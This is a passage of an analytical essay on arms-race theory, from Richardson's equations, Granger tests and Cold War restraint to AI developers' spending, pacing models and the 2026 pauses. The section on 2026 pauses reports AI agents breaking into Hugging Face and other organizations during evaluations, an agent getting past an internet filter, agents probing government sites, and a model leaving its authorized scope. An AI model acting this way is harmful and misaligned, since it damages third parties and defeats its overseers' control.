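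Industry can keep a build-up going as well. John Hines and two colleagues concluded in a 1995 study for the Pentagon that the Soviet Union built so many weapons mainly because its defence industry needed steady production. A factory with that need keeps making missiles whether or not the other side does. Enthusiasm for new technology can also drive a build-up. Herbert York, a former director of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, blamed "technological exuberance" for overwhelming other considerations. Elections add to the pressure to build, as Kennedy's campaign on the missile gap showed.

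States also have aims that don't depend on a rival's latest move. According to a *Research note* in the journal International Security, Soviet writers did not cite the 1950 US decision to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb as a stimulus for Soviet work on the bomb, though it looks like an obvious cause. The note adds that Soviet weapons decisions in the 1950s seem to have responded to internal pressures, with the two countries also having some influence on each other.

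China is a more recent example. Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023), in *A Misleading Metaphor*, point out that it kept a small nuclear arsenal for half a century while the superpowers had thousands of weapons. It then began expanding rapidly after the American stockpile had fallen by more than 80% from its level at the end of the Cold War. They attribute the expansion to a change of policy under Xi Jinping. This is good evidence that China was not matching American numbers, but it may have been reacting to something else, such as American missile defences, or reacting late because it could not previously afford to.

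### Why two rising budgets prove little

Suppose two countries raise their military spending without reacting to each other, one by 5% a year and the other by 7%. After 20 years the correlation between the two budgets is above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Almost any two quantities that grow steadily will correlate this strongly, even if they are unrelated.

Two neighbours can appear to be reacting to each other when both are responding to a common cause. Both may arm because of a war next door, or because a rise in the oil price has increased both governments' revenue. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2007), in *The Demand for Military Expenditure in Developing Countries*, compare this to a rising tide that lifts all boats.

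Researchers often remove the trends from X's and Y's spending and compare the remaining ups and downs. If X spends above its trend in the year after Y does, it is more likely that X was reacting to Y. But removing the trends can also remove the reaction. If X responds to Y slowly and smoothly over ten years, most of its response is in the trend.

### Granger causality

The economist Clive Granger proposed a more careful test in 1969. It asks whether Y's past spending improves a forecast of X's spending that already uses X's own past. A simple version is

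x(t) = c + p·x(t − 1) + q·y(t − 1) + error.

The researcher estimates this equation with and without the term in y and compares the forecast errors. If including y improves the forecasts by more than chance would explain, Y "Granger-causes" X. The researcher then swaps the two countries and repeats the test. The tests should find Granger causality in both directions if each country is reacting to the other, and in neither if each is building up for its own reasons.

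The test needs a lot of data, because a short series can make two countries look independent when they are not. Suppose the forecast uses the last two years of each country's spending, and including Y reduces the sum of squared errors by a quarter. With 30 yearly observations, the test statistic is (0.25/2)/(0.75/25), or about 4.2, which is above the 3.4 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. With 15 observations, the same improvement gives a statistic of only 1.7, and the threshold rises to 4.1.

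The test can also miss fast reactions. If X reads Y's published budget and matches it exactly within the year, the two yearly series are identical. Y's past budgets then add no information beyond X's own past budgets, so the test finds no causality even though X's budget is entirely a reaction to Y's.

Anticipation can reverse the result. In the earlier example, X ordered its missile before Y ordered the defence that X was preparing for, so the test would indicate that X influenced Y. A common cause that reaches one country sooner than the other can also mislead, because the first country's spending then helps to forecast the second's. A finding of Granger causality is about forecasting, and it supports a claim about reaction only if the researcher can rule out anticipation and common causes.

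### Twelve pairs of rivals

Majeski and Jones (1981) used this kind of test on twelve pairs of countries commonly described as being in arms races. Richardson's equations had rarely fitted such pairs well, which Majeski and Jones thought could mean either that the countries were not racing or that the equations described their race badly. They found that the two sides' spending was independent for most of the pairs.

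This result is striking because researchers had proposed these pairs as examples of arms races. It is also what one would expect from short yearly series when rivals react quickly or look ahead, so it is stronger evidence against Richardson's equations than against reaction in general. The few pairs that did show a connection should also be treated with caution, because testing twelve pairs in both directions means 24 tests, and about one would show a connection by chance at the 5% level.

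Researchers have tried many theories and statistical methods on Greece and Turkey without finding clear evidence of an arms race, according to Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2008), in *Determining Military Expenditures*. This is even though the two ought to be an easier case, as neighbours with a long-running dispute and no nuclear arsenals of their own. One of the methods, Markov switching, treats each country as being in one of a few conditions, such as high or low spending, and estimates how likely it is to move from one to another, without assuming that it adjusts its budget smoothly. If Turkey were reacting to Greece, it would be more likely to move to high spending when Greece was already there.

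Researchers have disagreed more about India and Pakistan. Dunne and colleagues called them one of the few pairs with consistent evidence of a Richardson-style race, although a year earlier they had written that studies of the pair had found every possible combination of results. Both papers cite 1994 work by Ido Oren, who added a measure of hostility based on recorded events between the two countries. He found that spending was higher when hostility was greater, and that at a given level of hostility, each country tended to spend less when the other spent more. On this account, bad relations drove both budgets, and the apparent race came from leaving hostility out of the model.

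Dunne and Smith surveyed this research in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007) and concluded that the strength of a reaction is unlikely to stay constant over time. If a country reacts strongly for ten tense years and not at all for twenty calm ones, a single coefficient estimated over all thirty will be too low for the tense years and too high for the calm ones. They also thought studying two countries in isolation had become misleading, because each also responds to the wider world.

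### Many countries at once

Later researchers found more reaction by combining many countries, which gave them far more data. Dunne and colleagues (2007) studied 98 developing countries from 1981 to 1997. They estimated how the share of national output a country spent on its military changed with its potential enemies' total military spending, allowing for war, democracy, population, trade and income.

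The effect of enemies' spending was positive and highly statistically significant, but small. When enemies' spending doubled, the share of output a country spent on its military was about 2.7% higher, which would take a country from 3% to about 3.08%. The share was about 77% higher for countries at war with another country.

This average concealed large differences between countries. When Dunne and colleagues let each country have its own reaction coefficient, they obtained 48 usable estimates. Nineteen were positive and significant, five were negative and significant, and 24 could not be distinguished from zero. They counted a result as significant at the 10% level, so chance alone would have produced about five significant estimates, far fewer than the nineteen positive ones. The best reading is that many countries spend more when their enemies do, but most do not measurably do so.

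Even the positive results may not show that countries react to their enemies' weapons. The measure of enemies' spending rises when an enemy buys more arms, but it also rises when a friendly country becomes an enemy. That country's entire military spending is then added to the total, even if it hasn't bought any new weapons.

The result also changed with the data. In the 2008 paper, which covered 136 rich and poor countries from 1988 to 2003, enemies' spending had a small, statistically insignificant effect. Spending by all the countries that might affect a country's security, friendly or not, had a strong positive effect in the sample that left out most members of the Cold War alliances. The earlier study had found the reverse. If a country's spending follows this wider group's spending rather than its enemies', a shared danger or imitation is a more natural explanation than a race.

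### American budgets fell while Soviet forces grew

Wohlstetter also objected more simply to the idea of a Soviet-American race. A country in a race should at least be spending more, and he showed that the United States was spending less. In 1974 dollars, its budget for strategic forces fell from well over $19 billion in three peak years between 1956 and 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The decline averaged about 8% a year over 13 years in which the Soviet Union built most of its long-range missiles.

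The arsenal itself did not grow steadily either. The United States had about 50 percent more offensive strategic warheads in 1972 than at the end of the 1950s, but their average explosive power had fallen by more than three quarters. The area they could destroy was about half what it had been in 1960. Wohlstetter thought people missed the decline because they noticed new weapons but paid no attention to old ones being retired, such as nearly 1,500 Air Force B-47 and RB-47 bombers.

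His budget figures left out shared costs such as intelligence and communications. Including them by one method used at the Brookings Institution still left a peak nearly double the 1974 level. Spending did fall, but from an expensive period when the United States was running large bomber fleets while buying its first missiles. Missiles in silos cost less to keep than bombers, so the budget could fall without the force becoming less threatening.

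Falling budgets are also weaker evidence against Richardson's equations than they appear, because in the equations a side builds in response to the weapons its rival has, not its rival's current spending. By the late 1960s the United States had finished building a large missile force, and the Soviets could have been reacting to that force while American spending fell.

The American side is harder to explain in this way, because the United States did not increase its budget as Soviet forces grew. Its reaction may have been weak or slow. Wohlstetter's figures stop in 1974, so they cannot show whether the American nuclear build-up of the 1980s was a delayed reaction to the Soviet one.

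### The official history

In the summer of 1974, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger commissioned a secret history of the competition, according to *US weapons secrets revealed*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Thomas Wolfe finished it in 1981 with Alfred Goldberg of the Pentagon's historical office. It covers 1945 to 1972 and draws on classified records that earlier critics could not use.

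May and his co-authors wrote that neither side had built its forces "only in direct immediate reaction" to the other. They found that each country responded slowly and selectively, in ways shaped by its budget, technology and military organizations. Wolfe had reached a similar view in 1973, in a classified study with Fritz Ermarth at RAND, an American research institute. Costlow and colleagues cite both studies as evidence against the arms race metaphor, but the studies are not fully independent, since Wolfe worked on both.

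The history describes "complex patterns of mutual influence." It is often cited as a refutation of action-reaction models, but the same passage also rejects other sweeping explanations, including "inexorable Soviet designs" and the momentum of technology, and so denies that independent drive explains everything.

### The National Institute study

*The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) is the longest recent attack on action-reaction theory. It examines major changes in American nuclear policy from the late 1960s onwards and includes interviews with more than a dozen former senior officials from both parties. It concludes that, with limited exceptions, history does not support the claim that American programmes drive an arms race.

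The National Institute for Public Policy, which published the study, has a position in this argument. It supports modernizing American nuclear forces and, in its summary of the study, calls the present programme "much-delayed". Critics of that programme use the action-reaction theory against it. Several of the people interviewed had also run the policies in question. They could speak with authority about why the United States built what it did, but with much less about the Soviet Union's reasons.

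Trachtenberg and colleagues dispute the claim that the United States led and the Soviets followed, but they do not deny that the two sides influenced each other. They describe American programmes as efforts to preserve deterrence against a massive Soviet build-up. Such efforts are reactions in Richardson's sense. In his terms, they argue that the American reaction coefficient was positive and the Soviet one close to zero.

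One of their examples doesn't fit even that. Richard Perle, a defence official under President Reagan, told them that the American decision to stop at 1,000 Minuteman silos gave the Soviets a fixed number of targets to design their forces against. If he was right, Soviet planners watched American numbers closely, and a smaller American force encouraged them to build more. That would be a negative reaction rather than no reaction.

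### Reaction in the kind of weapon

Supporters of the theory can reply that total spending is the wrong measure, because a country may respond to a rival by changing what it builds without changing how much it spends.

American multiple warheads are the clearest example. McNamara justified them as a response to the missile defences he expected the Soviets to build. The United States installed them while its strategic budget was falling and without adding missiles, so a statistical test on total spending or missile numbers would have found no reaction. The shrinking of American air defences may be another case. They fell from more than 8,000 aircraft and missiles in 1959 to less than a seventh of that in 1972. Defences against bombers were probably less attractive once the Soviets could attack with missiles.

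The 1995 study by Hines and his colleagues supports this reply on the Soviet side. They found that the Soviets responded to American advances in weapon quality, even though industry determined the quantity. Dunne and Smith also warn that researchers concentrate on races in numbers because those are easier to estimate, and that contests in quality between unlike opponents may matter much more.

Like McNamara's inclusion of potential moves, however, this reply makes the theory harder to test, because a historian with enough kinds of weapon to choose from can find a Soviet programme that came before almost any American one. It also concedes to the critics that there may be plenty of reaction and no acceleration if rivals mostly change the direction of each other's work. In AI, this would mean that a release often changes what rivals work on but seldom how fast they work.

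### AI spending and the dates of releases

AI developers have strong reasons to expand that don't depend on what rivals do, and the most obvious is customer demand. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue and usage grew about 80-fold on an annualized basis in the first quarter of 2026, while the company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold annual growth (Clubic, *'It surprised us'*, May 2026).

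Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to a Tom's Hardware report on their capital spending (2026). In July, Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. These increases may not be reactions to each other, even though they came in the same month. Both companies announce such changes with their quarterly results, which come out at about the same time. Both also rent computing power to other AI developers, and a rise in demand from those customers would have increased both plans.

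It is also easy to find a release just before any increase in spending. By the same calculation as for coinciding releases, if six developers each release six models a year on random days, about three out of four spending announcements would come within two weeks after a release, even if nobody was reacting.

Long contracts for computing power are a better test, because they commit a developer for years. OpenAI agreed on 6 October 2025 to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips, starting in the second half of 2026. On 3 November it announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon. Neither contract was a reaction to Gemini 3, the model that led Altman to declare a code red, because Google did not release it until 18 November. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft on the day Gemini 3 came out, but the companies must have started negotiating well before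 then.

The dates rule out a reaction to that particular release, but OpenAI may have anticipated it, since it knew months earlier that Google was working on a strong model. OpenAI may also have been reacting to everything rivals had done over the previous two years. To separate these motives from customer demand, a researcher would again need the company's internal plans, including its sales forecasts.

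A Granger test could not yet settle whether the companies are reacting to each other's spending. Quarterly spending from the start of 2023 to the autumn of 2026 gives only 15 observations, the same number as in the example where the test failed to detect a connection. The companies also publish their spending plans in advance, so rivals can respond before the money appears in the accounts.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index can show

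If a release made rivals develop new capability faster, the capability frontier should rise more steeply afterwards. The most convenient measure of the frontier is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. A later estimate, using data up to September 2026, put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

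Scores for four leading models give a rougher picture.

| Period | Rise in the best score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | 16.5 | about 9 |
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 7.7 | about 12 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 17 | about 16 |

Each figure depends on only two models, so the last row is weak evidence of an acceleration after GPT-5. The frontier rises in steps, and the slope depends on which step is the starting point. A one-point error in GPT-5's score would change the middle figure by 1.5 points a year. The estimates that use all the leading models stay at 14 to 15 points and give no good reason to think that the slope changed after DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3 or any other single release since 2024.

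The one clear change, around April 2024, is hard to attribute. It came a month after Claude 3, much too soon for a rival to have trained a better model in response, and 17 months after ChatGPT, about long enough for new data centres and research teams to have had an effect. Developers also began to train models to reason in 2024, and a better method could have steepened the line without any rivalry.

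A single release might also have an effect too small to see. Riggs guessed that Claude 3 could bring advanced AI forward by three months at worst. At 14 points a year, a three-month shift would raise all later scores by 3.5 points without changing the slope afterwards, like the jump in Richardson's runaway race. A one-month shift would raise them by only 1.2 points. With dozens of releases a year, nobody could tell which of them had caused such a small rise. The index also follows only the best model, so its trend would not change if a release led five weaker developers to double their pace but none of them took the lead.

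A steady slope is compatible with no reaction and with a great deal of it. Suppose two developers each improve by 14 points a year. They may ignore each other, with an independent drive of 14 points each. Or each may have an independent drive of only 7 points and add half of whatever the other is achieving:

7 + 0.5 × 14 = 14.

The two cases produce the same line unless something interrupts it. If one developer stopped for a reason unrelated to its rival, such as a fire at a data centre, the other would continue at 14 points a year in the first case and slow to 7 in the second.

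## Whether restraint is answered with restraint

Richardson's equations treat increases and decreases in arms alike. If each extra unit of Y's arms adds k to X's rate of building, each unit that Y gives up subtracts k. Applied to AI, the equations imply that anything that halted one developer, even a fire, would slow its rival. A developer that withholds a model to avoid speeding up its rivals assumes this symmetry, often without saying so.

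### What withholding a release assumes

Withholding a model that a rival doesn't know about avoids provoking the rival but doesn't slow it down. Rivals usually expect each other's next models, however, and order chips in advance to compete with them. Withholding an expected model slows a rival only if the rival lowers its estimate of the developer's capabilities and cuts its own plans. The action-reaction premise assumes that rivals respond to restraint in this way, just as they escalate in response to escalation.

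Suppose that in the stable example Y expects X to go from 2 units to 3, and has raised its rate of building by 0.5 in advance. X then stays at 2. The table shows some ways Y might behave.

| Y's behaviour | If X adds a unit | If X gives up a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Builds 0.5 faster | Builds 0.5 slower |
| Ratchet | Builds 0.5 faster | No change |
| Indifferent | No change | No change |
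| Opportunistic | Builds 0.5 faster | Builds faster, to take the lead |

Only a symmetric rival would drop the extra 0.5 in response to restraint. If the rival ratchets, a release does harm that holding back later can't undo. An indifferent rival responds to neither releases nor restraint.

Even a symmetric rival cuts back less than the developer that restrains itself. If X permanently lowers its independent drive from 1 to 0, X falls by 1.33 units to 0.67, and Y falls by half as much, to 1.33. In the runaway example, a single cut of one unit delays the race by about 0.37 time units. A developer that restrains itself should therefore expect to fall behind its rival, and has reason to do so only if it cares about the combined total.

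### Osgood's arms race in reverse

The psychologist Charles Osgood of the University of Illinois based a policy on the symmetry premise. "Every move in the cold war induces a corresponding military reaction", he told a disarmament group at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). This gave him hope that two governments so quick to copy each other's threats might also copy each other's concessions.

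Osgood called his method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. One side takes a small conciliatory step without waiting for a treaty. It announces the step publicly in advance, describes it as part of a deliberate policy, and invites the other side to reply in some form. If the other side does, the next step can be riskier. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes another rule from Osgood's 1962 book, that the initiatives must continue for a considerable time whether or not the other side responds. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) says each step has to be small enough to reverse safely but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed.

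These rules rely on more than Richardson's reaction coefficient. Removing a few weapons from a large arsenal barely changes the amount the rival faces, so its direct effect should be tiny. Osgood hoped to change what the rival believed about the other side's intentions, which in Richardson's terms would lower the rival's independent drive to arm. He wanted the steps to continue even if the rival did not reply, because a suspicious rival will probably take the first one for a trick.

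His early evidence was thin because it showed a change in editorials rather than in weapons. He told the Harvard group that newspapers in both countries had changed how they portrayed the other country after the Soviets returned airmen from an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane and Kennedy repeated that U-2 flights had stopped. Horowitz's *Unilateral Initiatives* quotes the political scientist Mulford Sibley, who agreed that the arms race consisted of unilateral steps but left open whether unilateral steps towards peace could work as well.

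### The nuclear test moratorium

A long trial of mutual restraint had just collapsed when Osgood spoke in October 1961. On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its most extensive series of nuclear tests so far, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the other nuclear powers to do the same. The United States went ahead with a large series of its own, and the Soviets resumed testing that autumn. A country that has just finished its tests gives up little by stopping, so the American response is weak evidence of how governments respond to a larger concession.

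The United States and Britain stopped nuclear testing on 31 October 1958, after a rush of last-minute tests in Nevada. They promised to refrain for a year as long as Western monitors detected no Soviet explosions, according to Time's *The Atom*. The Soviets tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped as well. In December 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the voluntary moratorium would expire at the end of the month. He said the United States would then be free to resume testing but promised to give notice first (Eisenhower, 1959, *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). Neither superpower tested in 1960.

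On 31 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began an extensive series of tests the next day. The United States started its own tests two weeks later, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. Burr and Montford (2003) attribute the end of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides, which in the United States came from people who wanted low-yield battlefield weapons.

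The United States and the Soviet Union both refrained from nuclear testing for nearly three years, and when the Soviets resumed in 1961, the United States quickly followed. But the moratorium mainly changed when the two governments tested. Eisenhower had said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue during the suspension, and the Soviets must have prepared their 1961 series while the moratorium was still in force. A halt to AI releases would have the same weakness if developers kept training models internally.

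The two sides could not agree on how to check for such preparations or for hidden underground tests. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviets feared that inspectors would discover how much they had exaggerated their number of missiles. This exaggeration, which had helped create the missile gap, also made it harder to agree on restraint.

### Kennedy's speech in 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. According to *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Bunn, 2023), the Soviets paused their tests too, printed his speech in their main newspapers and stopped jamming the radio broadcast of it. Within a month and a half, the two countries and Britain had completed a treaty that banned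 all but underground tests. Both superpowers then announced cuts in military spending, in the production of nuclear material for weapons and in front-line troops in Central Europe, without negotiating the details or verifying the cuts.

It is less certain whether this was a test of Osgood's method. Bunn thinks Kennedy drew on Osgood's ideas. But according to Clinton St. Quarterly, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said many years later that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Kennedy's team had also consulted the Soviets informally beforehand, whereas Osgood wanted each step to come as a surprise. This contact may have helped by letting Kennedy find out whether a reply was likely.

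The exchange had lost momentum by the autumn. According to a summary in Clinton St. Quarterly, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought it had succeeded too well, since the Soviets began offering their own initiatives and Washington feared losing control of the process. West Germany also objected, and an American election was approaching. According to the Belfer Center piece, however, Etzioni missed further steps under President Johnson. None of these steps stopped the main build-up. Both countries continued to test underground for decades, and the Soviet missile force kept growing.

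### The withdrawals of 1991

The reductions of 1991 went much further. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush promised to bring home and destroy the short-range nuclear weapons that American ground forces kept overseas, and to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines under normal circumstances. Eight days later Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar measures, including destroying all nuclear artillery shells, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* points out that the promises were politically but not legally binding, and that neither side could verify them.

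*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction in so short a time. That period starts before Bush's speech, so the initiatives may not account for all of it.

It is also hard to say which side was responding to the other. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Bush had taken up proposals that Gorbachev made years earlier. If so, an initiative can go unanswered for years and then succeed because circumstances have changed. By September 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart, and both governments had reason to want small, portable nuclear weapons back under central control whatever the other did. Each side's independent drive to arm had fallen, and its announcement made it easier for the other to do what it already wanted.

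### Harold Brown's remark

Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, supported arms control but did not think the Soviets had answered American restraint with restraint of their own. He told a congressional committee in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Trachtenberg and colleagues take this wording from the hearing record, and Arms Control Wonk quotes it slightly differently.

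People often quote Brown's remark that the Soviets built whether America built or cut to show that restraint fails, but it also undermines the idea that American building provoked them. The remark fits a country that builds at the same rate whatever its rival does. It also fits a ratchet, in which the Soviets built more when America built but did not cut back when America cut. The difference mattered to the American government because new American weapons would have no effect on Soviet building in the first case and would permanently increase it in the second.

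Trachtenberg and colleagues found virtually no evidence that American restraint had led to restraint by others. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, told them that the United States had reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each and Moscow had not followed. Henry Kissinger had told the Senate that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive missiles, but some later scholars concluded that it instead freed Soviet money for those missiles. An AI developer might likewise delay a release and use the freed computing power to train a bigger model.

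Their conclusion is too sweeping, because the test moratorium and the 1991 withdrawals were real reciprocal restraint, whatever else contributed to them. Each side already had reasons to stop, such as public alarm about fallout or fear of losing control of the weapons. The other side could also reply within days or weeks, since stopping a test requires no new factory. Restraint was much harder to obtain from a country that thought it was behind. The Soviets in the 1960s wanted to match American missiles, so an American pause gave them a chance to catch up. The wish to catch up does not explain everything they did, because they kept building after they had passed the American number of land-based missiles.

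### Racing and pacing in a formal model

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, asks when AI firms that care only about profit would restrain themselves. In its model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and can change speed at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed v between 0 and 1. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

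A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where α is larger than β. A firm's own progress raises its profit by more than equal progress by its rival lowers it, so both firms gain when they advance equally. Development costs nothing. In the simplest version, the risk is a constant rate λ whenever the frontier is above safety, and zero otherwise.

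Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety. If both race forever, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the risk λ. If both pace, moving exactly as fast as safety, their profits grow at v(α − β) without risk. Racing is better for both when λ is below (1 − v)(α − β), the growth they give up by pacing. In that case permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because either firm would do better by racing.

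Each firm must also consider that its rival may race regardless. A leader that slows briefly gives up profit growth of (1 − v)α and avoids the risk λ while it waits. If λ is above (1 − v)α, slowing is worthwhile even against such a rival, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two limits, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

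If α is 2, β is 1 and v is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. With a risk of 0.75, the chance of disaster is about 53% in each time unit of racing. That chance is high, but the firms' profits would grow 2.7-fold in the same time, and they ignore all harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier if firms take some of that harm into account. Faster safety progress also helps, since raising v to 0.8 lowers the limits to 0.2 and 0.4.

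When one firm is ahead in the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader waits, sometimes after racing a little further. Both hold back only once they are level. In one example, a leader at 0.20 slows to 0.5, the speed of safety, and a follower at 0.10 catches up after 0.2 time units. The leader accepts this because it expects the follower to hold back afterwards. If the follower were going to race forever, the leader would earn slightly less by slowing temporarily than by racing from the start (0.3396 versus 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit).

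Restraint also has to come early. If two evenly matched firms are already too far ahead of safety, they lose more than they gain by waiting for it to catch up. With a risk of 0.75 and a discount rate of 3 (how strongly firms prefer earlier profits), they stop racing only if safety will catch up within about 0.08 time units.

### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

Two firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks the pattern, but the threat works only if they notice a violation soon enough. The threat is therefore weaker when internal capability takes longer to become public and begin to affect profit and risk. If this lag is L, a firm that secretly races for that long gains a lead of L(1 − v) before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

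With the numbers above, the paper's formula gives the longest lag that still allows pacing.

| Risk while the frontier is above safety (per time unit) | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

If a time unit is one year, a three-month lag is short enough at a risk of 0.75 but far too long at 0.6. The paper concludes that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company. In the information models discussed earlier, by contrast, close rivals may take more risks once they know how close they are.

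Noticing that a rival has stopped can be just as important. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, one possible outcome is that neither firm ever stops. Faster news removes that outcome but tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. The paper opens with an exchange from January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

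Neither paper tests its model on data. Both also assume that firms understand the risk, but real developers disagree about how large it is. A developer that thinks the risk is 0.3 will race against one that thinks it is 0.9, even if each can see everything the other does.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic had trained its first Claude model by the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Its rivals did not slow down. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and launched ChatGPT in November. Google, which had kept its LaMDA chatbot from the general public, announced a public chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic had explained in *Core views on AI safety* that it changed course because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

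This is a poor test of the symmetry premise, because Anthropic had not invited others to hold back. Osgood's rules required a public announcement in advance, and a rival can't answer restraint that it doesn't know about. OpenAI had also begun work on GPT-4 before it could have reacted to Anthropic's choice. The episode does show that one developer's unannounced restraint did not stop others from releasing chatbots.

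### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, but each did so mainly because of its own incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it was preparing to deploy. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

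In late September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. The Press Trust of India attributed this to an agent that had got past an internet filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press attributed it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to its own models. It was also responding to its own model when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

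These pauses are therefore not answers to a rival's restraint. They could still show whether rivals react to it, since a developer that stops because of an accident resembles the one whose data centre catches fire. Other companies did continue to release models:

| Date in 2026 | Release or announcement |
|---|---|
| 10 August | Meta releases Muse Glimmer |
| 12 August | xAI releases Grok 4.6 |
| 2 September | Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash |
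| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access |

The release dates are weak evidence about the symmetry premise. Meta and xAI released their models before OpenAI announced its training pause, and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. Gemini 4 Argon came out only a few days after the September pause, so Google must have done most of the work on it earlier. A two-week pause is also too short for outsiders to detect a reaction, because at the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the whole frontier advances by about half a point in that time.

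### The pacing pledges

The clearest response to a rival's restraint came in September. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on the 12th, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

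Anthropic took a limited step in public and OpenAI responded with a similar one, which is close to what Osgood recommended, but neither promised to develop more slowly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators let rivals see a firm's internal progress sooner, which makes pacing easier to sustain but does not make firms choose it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, though a release date is weak evidence of the pace of development.

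Other executives responded less concretely. Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support for pacing, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Some critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. A smaller rival that suspects this is the motive has little reason to slow down in return.

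If evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor training as well as test finished models, they could observe whether one company slows down after the other does. Those observations would test the symmetry premise much better than release dates do.

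## Attributing an escalation to a single move

NDTV reports that Dario Amodei said Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022 because it worried that a release would "kick off an arms race". OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and many people have since blamed it for starting one. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* says that OpenAI "accidentally started an arms race". Capelouto (2023), in *ChatGPT turns 1 today*, credits the chatbot with an "arms race" among technology giants to release competitors quickly.

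Such claims sound like plain reports of what happened, but they usually rest on five premises, and each needs its own evidence.

| Premise | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Rivals changed course after the release | Their plans from before and after it |
| They would not have done so without it | What else was pushing them at the time, such as customers, investors or other rivals |
| They changed pace and not only timing | Chip orders, hiring, and the dates on which they planned to start training new models |
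| No other move would soon have had the same effect | What other developers had ready, and whether it would have alarmed rivals as much |
| The change lasted | Spending and progress a year or more later, compared with what was likely anyway |

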